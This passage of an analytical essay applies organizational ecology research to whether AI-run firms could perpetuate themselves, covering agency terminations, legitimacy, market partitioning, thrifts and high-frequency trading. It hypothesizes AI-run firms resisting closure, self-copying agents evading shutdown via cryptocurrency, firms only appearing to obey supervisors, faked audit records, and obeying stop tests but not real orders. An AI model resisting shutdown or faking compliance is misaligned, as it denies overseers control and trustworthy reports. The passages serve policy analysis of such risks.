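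Politics explains many of the deaths. Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. Agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) report in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts work. New businesses often have a similar peak after their initial money runs out.

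Supporters can also help an organization survive. Congress tried to eliminate four agencies in the 1980s and 1990s and succeeded with three. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) attributes the survival of the fourth, the National Endowment for the Arts, to a network of organizations that defended it. This fits Meyer and Zucker's argument, though a single survivor is weak evidence.

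Founders can also design an agency to last. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied the 63 federal organizations that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. About half lasted no more than 12 years, but 20 lasted at least 50, and 16 still existed in 2007. Those placed outside the existing bureaucracy had lasted an average of 36 years by then, compared with 23 for those inside it. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with design, since the government may have given independence to the agencies it considered most important.

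Democrats had created these organizations, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of those that ended. The eight relief organizations among the 63 lasted only about eight years on average. Their creators were still in power and willing to close them, which may not be true of a firm whose owner has stopped paying attention.

### Lasting through effort and through neglect

None of these records concerns AI-run firms, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Meyer and Zucker's theory implies that poorly performing AI-run firms would be easier to close than comparable human-run ones. If software did the work in the factory that earns 2%, the owners would still gain $3 million a year by closing it, but there would no longer be 600 workers who stood to lose $6 million. Local politicians would also care less about a firm that employed none of their voters.

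An AI-run firm would still have other defenders. A weak bank has the same reason to postpone recognizing a loss whether people or software run the borrower. Customers might resist closure if they had built their own systems around the firm's, and the firm could encourage this to make itself harder to close. Its agents might also lobby for it, though they have no wages to protect and need not care whether it continues.

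Gimeno and colleagues' theory suggests that AI-run firms would survive longer. Running a café is a full-time job, so the owner compares its profit with what she could earn working elsewhere. An AI-run firm may take only ten minutes of its owner's time a month. She gives up almost nothing by keeping it, so her threshold, the lowest profit at which she would keep it open, could fall to zero or slightly below.

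Suppose such a firm earns €15 a month, costs €20 a month to run, and would cost €400 in fees to close properly. It loses €60 a year, so the savings from closing it would take almost seven years to cover the fees, and the owner may not bother. If the firm has €1,200 in its account, it can continue for twenty years without a new customer or more money from her, and she may have forgotten that it exists.

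This firm lasts through neglect. Nobody has a good enough reason to end it, and it would close at once if its owner asked. A firm lasts through effort if people or software act to keep it going, for example by finding new customers, persuading a lender to wait or contesting a closure order. The Japanese families that adopted capable heirs and the workers at Rath both did this. Many cases will be mixed, since even a neglected firm has to pay for its server, file annual accounts and replace a model that its supplier retires. Software that handled these chores would prevent most of the accidents that now end forgotten businesses.

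Zhang and Shang's simulated agents used so much energy calling their own models that, on average, they stopped sooner than an agent that did nothing would have. A struggling firm might likewise shorten its life by paying for constant attempts to rescue itself. But a firm can survive by doing nothing only while its bills are small, and one that owes €50,000 a month in rent and interest can't do so for twenty years.

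Most AI-run firms that last without performing would therefore probably survive through neglect, but those that actively try to survive would probably control most of the money and influence. A million firms like the one in the example would hold €1.2 billion in total, but each would have only €1,200 and no plan to use it. A single firm with €1.2 billion could buy its suppliers and hire lawyers. A regulator worried about self-perpetuating organizations should be more concerned about the large firm, even if most registered companies were forgotten ones.

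Neglected firms could still influence later ones. Founders who wanted a durable model might copy the oldest firms they could find. They would adopt automatic renewals and low running costs without learning how to attract customers, and their firms would last for the same reason as the originals. If founders instead copied growing firms, neglected firms would have few imitators however long they lasted.

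Owners could find out which explanation applies by ordering a random sample of their unprofitable firms to close. If nearly all closed within days, neglect had kept them going. If many delayed or found someone to object, researchers could look for the agents, lenders or customers responsible.

The remedies would differ too, because a rule that ended every firm unless its owner renewed it each year would remove most forgotten firms, but a firm with active defenders would be renewed every time. The New Deal organizations are a reason for caution about such rules. Eleven of them began with a sunset clause, which sets a date for an organization to end, and they still lasted about 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the rest. The renewal rule would remove even fewer AI-run firms if owners could leave the renewal to the firm's own software.

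## Studies of legitimacy, imitation and law as filters

A rule that ends firms unless somebody renews them works only if an outsider can refuse to renew them. Banks, insurers, registries and courts already make such decisions about ordinary firms. They seldom see how well a firm does its work, so they look for the features they expect of a proper business. An organization is legitimate if these outsiders, its customers and the public accept it. If acceptance helps firms survive, outsiders act as a filter on AI-run firms, and the traits they favor may not be the most profitable ones.

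### Structures adopted for acceptance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many departments and procedures because society considers them proper, whether or not they improve the work. For example, a company may employ economists whose forecasts nobody reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them to show they acted prudently. Organizations with the expected departments and procedures get loans, donations and customers more easily, so they should last longer even if they are no more efficient.

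These features often get in the way of practical work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations cope by decoupling, or letting the official structure and the daily work drift apart. Inspections would expose the gap, so organizations try to keep them rare and ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by taking credentials at face value.

Acceptance matters less where buyers can easily judge what they are getting. The success of an AI-run firm that delivers groceries would therefore depend mainly on price and punctuality, while the success of one that audits accounts or teaches children would depend more on whether it looks like a proper auditor or school.

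In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organizations in an established field become so alike, a process they called isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell attributed it more to the state and the professions than to market competition, and distinguished three pressures:

- Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organizations that a firm depends on. A bank that lends only against audited accounts makes all its borrowers keep similar books.
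- Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody knows what works. In the late nineteenth century, Japan modeled its new navy on Britain's.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. Accountants who trained on the same textbooks set up similar controls wherever they work.

### Whether accepted organizations last longer

Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, tested whether young voluntary social service organizations in Toronto died more often than older ones because they had not yet learned to coordinate their work or because outsiders had not yet accepted them. A listing in the community directory, a charitable registration number and a large board at birth each significantly lowered the death rate. Most internal changes had no effect, although replacing the chief executive also lowered the death rate. The results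 therefore favored the explanation based on outside acceptance. If they apply to AI-run firms, a new firm that copied all its routines from a template would still have much of the disadvantage of being new.

Joel Baum and Christine Oliver studied child care organizations in the same city between 1971 and 1987. Some had ties to established institutions, such as a service contract with the city government or premises shared with a school or church. These organizations were significantly less likely to fail, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. If AI makes firms very cheap to start, ties like these could matter most in the most crowded markets.

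Ruef and Scott (1998), in *A Multidimensional Model of Organizational Legitimacy*, found a similar pattern among 143 hospitals over 46 years. Acceptance of a hospital's management and acceptance of its medical work both improved its chances of survival, but the strength of each effect varied with the institutions that governed health care at the time.

An article in the Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange reports that joining a trade association reduced a new venture's hazard of failing by about 38%, and registering with a government agency reduced it by 27%. For a venture with a 20% chance of failing in a year, joining would lower that chance to about 12%, and registering would lower it to about 15%.

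All of these studies measure acceptance more directly than density does, but none assigned it at random. A directory may list organizations that already look healthy, and well-connected founders can recruit larger boards. Founders who take the trouble to register are probably also more committed to their business. This last explanation would not apply to AI-run firms, because software could register many of them with little effort. Registration would then be weak evidence of commitment and might no longer predict survival.

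Most of the evidence also comes from charities, nurseries and hospitals, where quality is hard to judge. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, acceptance should matter more in these fields than in most markets. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2017) still cites the Toronto study of voluntary services as evidence that legitimacy affects performance and survival.

In a 2009 meta-analysis, Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander found that the three pressures to conform make organizations more alike, but only modestly, and that conformity tends to go with better performance.

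### Companies without human members

AI software cannot own a bank account or sue a customer in its own name. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, note that legal systems do not recognize AI software as an independent legal actor and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable. They cite a preliminary 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the developers of a chatbot, which was not itself a defendant.

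A company, on the other hand, can own property, make contracts and sue, whoever makes its decisions. Software may therefore need no rights of its own if it can act through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in a series of articles from 2014 that American law might permit this even without a human owner. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose internal rules come largely from a private agreement among its members:

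1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement that commits the company to act as the software decides.
3. She transfers the software and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company without any members.

Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thought a founder might be able to override such a rule in the operating agreement, or avoid it by setting up two companies that own each other. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, replied that legislators never intended these statutes to allow memberless companies and that courts would probably reject the arrangement. Lynn LoPucki accepted that it could work but considered it dangerous, because such a company has no people for punishment to deter. He also doubted that states would prohibit it, since they compete for company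 registrations. No reported American decision appears to have settled the dispute.

The dispute bears directly on self-perpetuation, because a memberless company would have no shareholder who could demand its cash or sell it.

Bayern's method is harder to use with corporations than with LLCs. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be human, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. A paid nominee who signs whatever the software drafts could formally satisfy either rule, but might be liable for neglecting a director's duties.

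Legal changes in 2025 could help AI-run organizations in some ways and hinder them in others. In March, the United States Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who ultimately owns them. The same month, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for American copyright, so an AI-run publisher could struggle to stop competitors from copying books that its software wrote alone. In November, Britain's company registry began requiring new directors to verify their identity, which makes invented directors harder to use.

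Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-funding agents a limited legal personality, so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that developers might use full legal personality to avoid liability, and would prefer rules that let authorities freeze an agent's funds while the people who enable or profit from it stay liable. If every AI-run firm had to post a €10,000 bond, firms with large reserves could do so most easily, so a rule meant to protect the public would also select for some of the same firms as hoarding does.

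### Banks, insurers and platforms

A company that is formally legal still needs other firms to do business with it. Banks have to identify their customers, insurers base premiums partly on whether a firm takes accepted precautions, and platforms can suspend accounts, as LinkedIn has done with AI agents. An insurer might demand the name of a person who can stop the software, even where no law requires it.

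Qu and colleagues expect agents that cannot open bank accounts to use cryptocurrency. Whoever holds the keys to a wallet controls its funds, and some providers of computing power and language models accept such payments. These agents could also copy themselves to new servers when a provider shuts one down. Their lineage persists, in Qu and colleagues' account, if

rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns.

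Suppose each agent produces new copies at a rate of 2% a day and providers shut down 2.5% of agents a day. The population halves in about 139 days. If providers shut down only 1.5% a day, it doubles in the same time, so a small change in enforcement can determine whether the population grows or shrinks. These figures leave out bankruptcy. If another 1% of agents run out of money each day, the population shrinks at either level of enforcement.

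Qu and colleagues conclude that central control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of such agents. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that banks could eliminate them. But the selection argument is about which firms become common, so a filter that keeps a form rare is still a strong one. A firm without a bank account could still sell data to other software, but it would struggle to supply a supermarket or a hospital.

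The filter may also split the population into firms that banks accept and firms that rely on cryptocurrency. Benedict points out that regulators assume they can identify a decision-maker, hold that person accountable and do so within their own jurisdiction. The first group would have to keep these assumptions true, while the second would gain from undermining them, for example by moving between countries. Tighter rules could therefore make the accepted firms more compliant and the excluded ones better at evasion, provided that the excluded ones can still find customers.

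Developers' own interests may leave humans with some control at first. Qu and colleagues describe agents whose copies all share one wallet with the developer, agents that keep their own wallets but pay the developer a share, and agents that keep everything. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Only a developer who shares the wallet, however, can stop the agents by withdrawing the money.

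### Real oversight and its appearance

The filter could work against self-perpetuation. If banks and insurers require that a person be able to stop the firm, firms that obey their owners would last longer than firms that resist them. But the filter could also favor firms that only appear to obey, or firms that so many people depend on that nobody dares to close them.

The outcome depends heavily on how often outsiders check. Suppose 1,000 AI-run firms each name a human supervisor, but only half of the supervisors can actually stop their firms. Each year, 10% of all the firms fail for business reasons, and supervisors close another 3% of the firms they control. After 20 years, about 31 firms with real supervisors remain and about 61 with nominal ones. The share of firms with real oversight has fallen from half to about a third, although every firm met the requirement to name a supervisor.

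If inspectors detect 5% of the nominal arrangements a year and banks cut those firms off, only about 19 firms with nominal arrangements last 20 years, compared with the same 31 firms with real supervisors. The two groups last equally long if inspectors detect 3% a year, the rate at which real supervisors close firms. If real supervisors also reduced business failures from 10% to 7% a year, the two groups would last equally long without any inspections.

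Regulations have traditionally weighed more heavily on small organizations, which have to deal with several levels of government, according to work that Singh and Lumsden review. But an AI-run firm with no staff could write a safety policy, an audit report and records of meetings that never took place in a few minutes. AI could therefore make such documents nearly worthless as evidence. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that inspectors would still check too rarely, since outsiders find it easier to trust a document than to check it.

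Yet software also makes real inspection easier. Benedict proposes publicly auditable records and a switch that lets regulators stop an organization that endangers financial markets. A bank could also order each AI-run customer to suspend payments for an hour, at random times, and check whether it complied. Nobody could test a human board's obedience so easily. The test would fail if customers could tell it from a real closure order and obeyed only the test.

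Inspections are less useful when a firm survives because others depend on it. Meyer and Rowan cited Lockheed and Penn Central as companies that survived bankruptcy by becoming partly components of the state. Lockheed avoided bankruptcy because Congress guaranteed its loans in 1971, but the example still shows the government rescuing a firm it considered too important to lose. An AI-run firm that ran payroll for 40,000 small businesses might be in a similar position. A court that would close a tiny firm for having a sham supervisor might only fine this one. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring such firms to keep a tested plan for transferring their customers to a competitor.

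Large firms can also change the filter itself. Meyer and Rowan describe how carmakers tried to shape public opinion and legal standards to favor their own cars. AI-run firms might similarly lobby for a standard that counts a dashboard nobody watches as human oversight.

The Toronto studies cannot show whether child care centers with city contracts survived because of real oversight or because the city depended on them. A center with a contract had met the city's requirements, but the city would also have had to find other places for the children if it closed.

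Meyer and Rowan suggested a better starting point, an experiment in which banks consider loans to organizations that differ only in their formal features. Researchers could show loan officers three otherwise identical versions of an application from an AI-run firm. The first would name no supervisor, the second would name one, and the third would add a verified record of the times she stopped the software. Lenders would be selecting for real oversight if the record raised the approval rate well above that for a name alone, and for appearance if the name alone was as effective as the record.

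Researchers would then need to link the results of unannounced stop tests to later survival. Acceptance would be working against self-perpetuation if firms that failed the tests closed sooner than the others, but not if they lasted as long or longer. To test whether having dependent customers protects firms, researchers could compare the penalties for similar violations by firms with few and many such customers, while allowing for the larger firms' better lawyers.

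### Firms built on the same models

Outside pressures usually take time to make organizations alike, but AI-run firms may be alike from the start if they use the same few models and templates. A founder who asks a model how large a reserve to hold will probably get much the same answer as her competitors, so the model's advice has the effects of both imitation and professional training.

Similarity slows selection. In the Price equation, if a trait has a steady effect on the number of offspring, the selection term is

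b × Var(z),

where b is the proportional gain in offspring for each unit of the trait and Var(z) is the trait's variance. Suppose each additional month of cash reserves raises a firm's offspring by 1%. If reserves have a standard deviation of 4 months, selection raises the average by 0.01 × 16 = 0.16 months per generation. If the standard deviation is only 1 month, the increase is 0.01 months, one sixteenth as much.

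Firms that use the same model can still differ, though. All the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market ran on one model, yet small differences in their instructions were enough for selection to change the population greatly. Firms would also differ in their money, customers and past decisions. Meyer and Rowan thought human organizations in the same industry often share a formal structure but differ in daily practice. In AI-run firms, the shared model may make daily practice more uniform, and the firms may differ in their contracts and ownership instead.

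If AI-run firms differed mostly by which model they ran on, selection could act on only a handful of types. Banks could remove one type in a day by refusing every firm that ran on a particular model, including firms that had done nothing wrong. Suppliers would then have a strong reason to build models that banks accept, and the suppliers' choices could determine how thousands of firms respond to an order to close.

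## Industry histories of new forms displacing old ones

Even if banks and suppliers accept AI-run firms, human-run firms would not necessarily disappear. New organizational forms have sometimes replaced older ones almost completely and sometimes coexisted with them. Sociologists have studied both outcomes, mainly among newspapers, breweries and savings associations.

### Generalists and specialists

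Organizational ecologists call an organization a generalist if it draws on a wide range of customers and other resources, and a specialist if it depends on a narrow range. A supermarket is a generalist and a cheese shop is a specialist. Hannan and Freeman suggested in 1977 that specialists do better in stable environments and generalists in unstable ones. *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations* (Freeman and Hannan, 1983) developed the idea. The cheese shop probably serves cheese buyers better than the supermarket, because all its stock and skill go into cheese. But if a health scare halves cheese sales, the shop may close, while the supermarket loses only a little revenue.

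In 1985 Carroll proposed that the two kinds also depend on each other. His model, called resource partitioning, works as follows:

1. Most customers want something similar, and generalists compete for this center of the market. The larger ones have lower costs per customer, because they spread fixed costs over more sales.
2. The smaller generalists fail, and a few large firms come to hold most of the market.
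3. The failed firms had each served slightly different customers at the edges. As George (2002) explains, the survivors may find it too costly to stretch their efforts over all of these groups.
4. Specialists move into the space. More of them open, and fewer fail.

Suppose a city has 100,000 newspaper readers. Five dailies cover national news, and each also has a following at the edge of the market, such as farmers or racing fans. Together they satisfy 95,000 readers. If a weekly needs 3,000 readers to break even, the other 5,000 can support one. High fixed costs then drive four dailies out of business. The survivor writes for the broadest audience and satisfies 80,000 readers, which leaves 20,000, enough for six weeklies. The city now has seven newspapers instead of six, although one daily has four fifths of the readers.

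Carroll and Kovács (2010), in *Niche width and scale in organizational competition*, used a computer model to explore when a market divides as in the newspaper example. The model included two forces, the advantage of scale and the principle of allocation, which holds that an organization serving a wider range of customers serves each of them less well. Large organizations dominated when only scale mattered strongly, and narrow specialists multiplied when only the penalty for breadth did. A divided market appeared when both forces were present.

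### Newspapers and breweries

Carroll developed his model to explain newspapers. According to his 1996 review, tests in newspaper publishing, winemaking, car-making, banking, integrated circuits and medical imaging supported it. *Resource distributions and market partitioning* (Boone, Carroll and van Witteloostuijn, 2002) applied the theory to Dutch daily newspapers between 1968 and 1994, using the distribution of market resources, such as readers, to explain why generalists become concentrated in the first place. The model applies only when many customers at the center of the market want similar products, since no daily in the example could have grown so large if the city's readers had wanted a hundred different newspapers.

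In the American beer industry, Anheuser-Busch's share of domestic production rose from about 6% in 1950 to nearly 55% in 2001. According to George, the management scholar Michael Porter cited brewing as a typical industry in which economies of scale keep newcomers out. Yet the number of brewing firms rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, and almost all the newcomers were small. In late 1989, Carroll and his colleague Anand Swaminathan counted 200 breweries: 25 mass producers, 71 microbreweries and 104 brewpubs, which sell beer where they brew it. Microbreweries and brewpubs made up seven eighths of the breweries but had a minimal share of the market.

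Carroll and Swaminathan (2000), in *Why the microbrewery movement?*, argued that the growth of the largest brewers and the rise of small ones were connected, as resource partitioning predicts. They added that drinkers cared who made the beer. Large brewers had responded with their own specialty beers, and George reports that some were as good as the microbrews and more consistent, but many craft drinkers rejected them. Some large brewers then hid their connection to these labels, and supporters of small breweries tried to expose it. Contract brewers, which rent other companies' equipment, also seemed less authentic than microbreweries with their own.

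This preference isn't universal. In Hong Kong, people remembered home brewing as unhygienic and uneven in quality, so traditional methods had little appeal. Small American airlines advertised their ties to large carriers because the association reassured passengers.

The beer figures don't prove that concentration caused the new breweries, since much else changed over the same years. Carroll considered two other common explanations, ready-made brewing equipment and the more varied tastes of affluent drinkers, and judged that neither explained the new breweries well. But he was defending his own theory, and other ecologists had a rival one. William Barnett proposed that organizations become weaker competitors as they grow, because their strong activities subsidize weak ones and their size shields them from failure. Concentrated industries would then attract newcomers because their largest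 firms had become vulnerable. Barnett found support for his model among breweries and telephone companies.

Under resource partitioning, the newcomers should mostly stay at the edges of the market, whereas under Barnett's model they might eventually take the center. Brewing had already become less neatly divided by 1995, when most mass producers made at least one beer for craft drinkers and many microbreweries sold theirs nationally. According to UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, Swaminathan advised small brewers to be cautious about expanding, because an authentic local identity was one of the main ingredients of their success.

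### Savings associations designed to end

Early American savings associations, or thrifts, began as clubs of neighbors who wanted to buy houses. In a terminating association, members started paying in together, took turns borrowing, and dissolved the association once everyone had been served. Later types of association let people join at any time, relied more on professional managers, and had no planned end. These permanent associations almost entirely replaced the terminating ones.

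Haveman and Rao (1997), in *Structuring a Theory of Moral Sentiments*, concluded that thrifts changed mainly through selection. The population had become more mobile and more mixed, which made it harder to rely on neighbors staying for years. The Progressive movement, which admired expertise and efficient administration, changed ideas about how a thrift should work. Existing associations struggled to adopt a form based on such different ideas. Most were also small, so people could easily close one and open another.

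The case bears directly on self-perpetuation, because terminating associations, which were designed to close, gave way to permanent ones. Durability alone can explain part of the change. If founders start ten of each kind every year, and terminating associations last ten years while 3% of permanent ones close each year, the numbers settle at 100 terminating and about 333 permanent. Permanent associations then make up 77% of the total without being any better at housing their members. Terminating associations would keep the other 23% indefinitely, so they could disappear only if founders stopped starting them. Founders had good reason to stop, since a newcomer to town could join a permanent association without waiting for a new club to form. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change came from durability and how much from convenience.

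A register would also record a closure whenever a terminating association finished its job, making the form look less successful than it was.

Beer and thrifts differed in at least four ways:

| Condition | American beer | Early thrifts |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Strong in mass production | Weak, since most associations were small |
| Customers' attachment to a kind of producer | Many craft drinkers rejected mass producers | Ties between neighbors weakened as people moved more |
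| Law and politics | States began to allow brewpubs in the 1980s | Progressives favored expert management |
| Whether existing organizations could adopt the new method | Large brewers could copy the beer but not the identity | Conversion was difficult |

The two cases differ in four ways, so nobody can tell which difference decided the outcome. The table is still a useful list of things to check for AI-run firms.

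### Center, edges or absorption

AI-run firms might take the center of each market while human-run firms keep the edges. This is most likely where the product is standard, software makes it more cheaply, and customers don't care who provides it. In financial markets, for example, automated trading firms displaced many human dealers.

How much business people would keep depends on the price difference. Craft beer sold for about twice the price of ordinary beer. If an AI-run bookkeeping service charges €40 a month and a human bookkeeper needs to charge €100, the human's customers would pay 2.5 times as much, a larger markup than craft beer drinkers accepted. If 3% of the 10,000 small businesses in a town were willing to pay it, those 300 customers would support six bookkeepers with 50 clients each.

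Those customers would also need to know which firms are run by people. An AI-run firm could present itself as a family business, much as large brewers sold beer under labels that looked like those of small breweries. In some trades, customers might prefer the software if they associate human work with mistakes, as Hong Kong drinkers associated home brewing with mistakes.

A second possibility is that AI-run firms also take the edges of the market. Specialists survive in Carroll's model because large firms find small groups of customers too expensive to serve. Software could remove much of that expense. If the surviving daily in the example could profitably publish a separate edition for 300 readers, it could serve groups far too small to support a weekly. In the terms of Carroll and Kovács's model, AI would weaken the penalty for breadth and leave the advantage of scale, and large organizations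 dominate under those conditions. One owner with 200 specialized AI-run firms could produce the same result, although a business register would list many small firms instead of one large one.

However, AI-run firms may not need to be large to benefit from scale. A brewer had to own a big plant to brew cheaply, but a tiny firm can rent the same AI model as a huge one. The center of the market might then contain thousands of small AI-run firms that depend on a few large suppliers. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání* reports that many people who run businesses alone pay what they save on wages to the companies that supply models and computing. Cheap products are also easy to copy, so these businesses have a harder time keeping customers.

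Finally, existing firms might adopt the technology, so that no separate form appears. Thrifts had trouble converting because the new form required members to think differently about how to deal with each other. An insurance company can buy software without becoming a different form of organization, at least while people keep control of strategy. If its managers later hand strategy over to AI too, the company becomes an AI-run organization. The AI-run form could therefore become common through adaptation even if AI-run startups never did well.

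### AI-native firms in 2025 and 2026

Data on "AI-native" firms, which build their products or operations around AI, offer a partial test. CzechCrunch cites a Harvard Business School study of 50,000 startups in which firms focused on AI had about a quarter fewer employees than the others. The study appears to be *AI-Native Firms*, by Kim and Koning (2026), and CzechCrunch's account combines two samples. The 25% gap comes from nearly 2,900 startups from the accelerator Y Combinator. In a much larger sample of venture-backed companies, the gap was 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

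Both figures compare firms in the same industry that started at about the same time. Without that adjustment, the AI startups from Y Combinator averaged 13 employees and the others 42, a gap of nearly 70%. Most of that gap therefore reflects the firms' industry and age.

Kim and Koning also found that entry-level workers and managers each made up about a 15% smaller share of staff at AI-native startups than at other startups. The AI-native firms were smaller but had similar valuations, though valuations measure what investors expect, not how long firms last. Fortune (2026) reports that employees at the AI-native firms more often held advanced degrees and came from prestigious employers, which could help explain why the firms needed fewer of them.

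Startups that built AI into their product had smaller staffs, but advertising for workers who used AI tools did not predict a smaller staff once Kim and Koning controlled for other differences. HCAMag reports that the gap was widest in services such as health care and media, where AI-native firms had about 30% as many employees as comparable firms. This is consistent with software taking over work that once needed a large staff. It is little evidence of a change in who runs the firm, since a company with 13 employees and somewhat fewer managers is still run by humans. The startups also date from 2020 to 2024, before many of the more capable AI agents existed.

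New firms of this lean kind seem to be multiplying. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) compared American industries by how much their work overlapped with tasks people already used the chatbot Claude for. After ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose 20% in the more exposed industries relative to the others, and the new firms were about 25% smaller. Those two figures would imply 10% fewer jobs in new firms (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90), but Bena and colleagues found 7% more. They took entry, firm size and employment from different databases, so the figures don't describe exactly the same firms.

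Payroll records suggest a smaller change. Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders* found that startups founded in 2024 in AI-enabled industries had about 6% fewer employees after a year than similar ones founded in 2023. But Gusto's payroll records only cover firms that pay people, so they would miss the firms closest to being run by AI.

Existing firms are changing as well. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 startups founded before ChatGPT. They estimated that a startup whose tasks were all exposed to generative AI would have cut employment by 8%. The average startup's exposure was 31%, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. The more exposed startups also became more likely to reach the top quarter for sales. Founders who could program made the largest cuts, so a firm's ability to change form may depend on who runs it. New startups roughly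 replaced the lost jobs.

Large companies have adopted AI early too. The August 2026 paper *How Organizations Use AI* compared public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's subscription for organizations, with those that had not. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion, while the median non-adopter had 424 employees and $210 million. This comparison exaggerates the lead of large firms, since small ones can use cheaper subscriptions. Some companies have also cut many jobs. HCAMag reports that the payments company Block announced it would go from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and that its chief executive credited AI tools. Executives may prefer that explanation to admitting that they had hired too many people.

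*Mapping AI into Production* gives better evidence that firms can learn to convert. In a field experiment with 515 startups, some were told how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, and these found 44% more uses for it than the rest did. If firms fail to convert in large part because they don't know how, existing firms could copy the new methods faster than new firms could replace them.

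So far, the evidence best fits absorption combined with more entry by small human-run firms. It doesn't rule out displacement later, because none of these studies identifies firms in which AI makes the decisions. To test whether such firms take the center or the edges of the market, researchers would need their market shares and the prices their customers pay. They would also need to offer customers the same service under human-run and AI-run labels and compare sales.

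### Why these histories give no odds

The outcome of an industry history can depend on when it ends. An observer in 1983 would have concluded that a few giants had taken over brewing, but by 2000 the giants coexisted with smaller brewers. Ecologists also tend to choose industries with good records and interesting changes. They seldom write about new forms that a few founders tried and abandoned, so published cases probably overstate how often new forms succeed.

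Even a fair sample of this size would leave the chance of displacement very uncertain. If a new form had displaced the old one in one of four randomly chosen industries, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from under 1% to about 80%. The four conditions in the table also allow sixteen combinations, even if each is simply present or absent, and a handful of histories can't cover them all. AI-run firms may also face conditions that no brewery or thrift did, since an owner can copy them exactly and a supplier can change thousands of them overnight.

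A forecast for each trade would be easier to defend than one for the whole economy. Researchers can now measure the price difference between human-run and AI-run bookkeepers and the share of customers who will pay it, but both could be quite different for funeral directors.

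## High-frequency trading firms as an automated population

Automated firms have taken over most of the work of human dealers in securities trading. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill point out in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), but trading in shares, futures and currencies is now almost entirely electronic. High-frequency trading firms are the closest existing example of many largely automated organizations competing intensely.

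### What the software decides

A high-frequency trading firm buys and sells securities with its own money and usually holds them briefly. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, studied 16 such firms in Sweden's stock market. The typical firm in the study held a position for about 55 seconds.

Many of these firms are market makers. A market maker might offer to buy a share at £10.00 and sell it at £10.01, earning a penny whenever one investor sells to it and another buys from it. Other firms look for price differences between related markets. If the price of futures on a share index jumps in Chicago, the shares in the index will probably rise too, and a fast firm can buy them before the sellers raise their prices.

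Software at high-frequency trading firms decides when to place, change or cancel each order, because nobody can react within a few microseconds (millionths of a second). People write the strategies, choose the markets, set limits on losses and decide how much to spend on faster equipment. The firms delegate only operations to software, so they don't meet the definition of an AI-run organization.

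### Entry, crowding and mergers

GETCO and Jump Trading began in Chicago in 1999, Flow Traders in Amsterdam in 2004 and Virtu in New York in 2008. Nobody seems to have published a complete record of foundings and closures, so ecologists can't yet estimate the population's founding and mortality rates.

There is better evidence on what happens when more firms enter a single market. Brogaard and Garriott (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, studied Alpha, a new Canadian stock exchange that 11 high-frequency traders joined over four years. As they joined, other investors' trading costs on Alpha fell. In an earlier version of the study, Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets (2014) found that entrants took trading volume from the firms already there. Revenue data also suggested that entry made high-frequency trading less profitable. Density dependence predicts this kind of crowding. However,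 a firm that already traded elsewhere could count as an entrant, so the study is better evidence about competition than about the founding of firms.

GETCO's accounts show how quickly a leading firm could decline. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from public filings that Baron and colleagues collected. The last two columns are their percentages multiplied by GETCO's revenue.

| Year | Trading revenue | Communications, data and equipment costs | Trading profit |
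|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 955 | 79 | 569 |
| 2010 | 865 | 115 | 445 |
| 2011 | 897 | 143 | 462 |
| 2012 | 527 | 138 | 197 |

Revenue fell by 45% in three years, while spending on communications, data and equipment rose by about 75%. Trading profit fell by nearly two thirds.

GETCO's decline isn't enough to show that the whole industry's revenue fell after 2009. Virtu's trading revenue rose from $449 million in 2011 to $758 million in 2015, and Flow Traders' more than tripled between 2012 and 2015. The 16 firms' combined revenue in Sweden rose slightly between 2010 and 2014. But firms that prepare to sell shares to the public are usually doing well, so Virtu and Flow Traders probably did better than the industry as a whole.

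In December 2012 GETCO agreed to merge with Knight Capital, a large American broker and market maker. The combined company, KCG, began in July 2013, and Virtu bought it in 2017. Three well-known firms had become one without any going bankrupt, which fits the records of listed companies, where mergers are far more common than bankruptcies. The largest automated traders now include Jane Street and Citadel Securities, which are privately owned and disclose less than listed firms such as Virtu.

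### Relative speed and lasting profit

Baron and colleagues used a regulator's records that identified the traders in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They measured a firm's reaction time, or latency, as how long it took to send an order after somebody traded against one of its waiting orders. To capture how fast each firm could be, they used the reaction time that only 0.1% of its responses beat.

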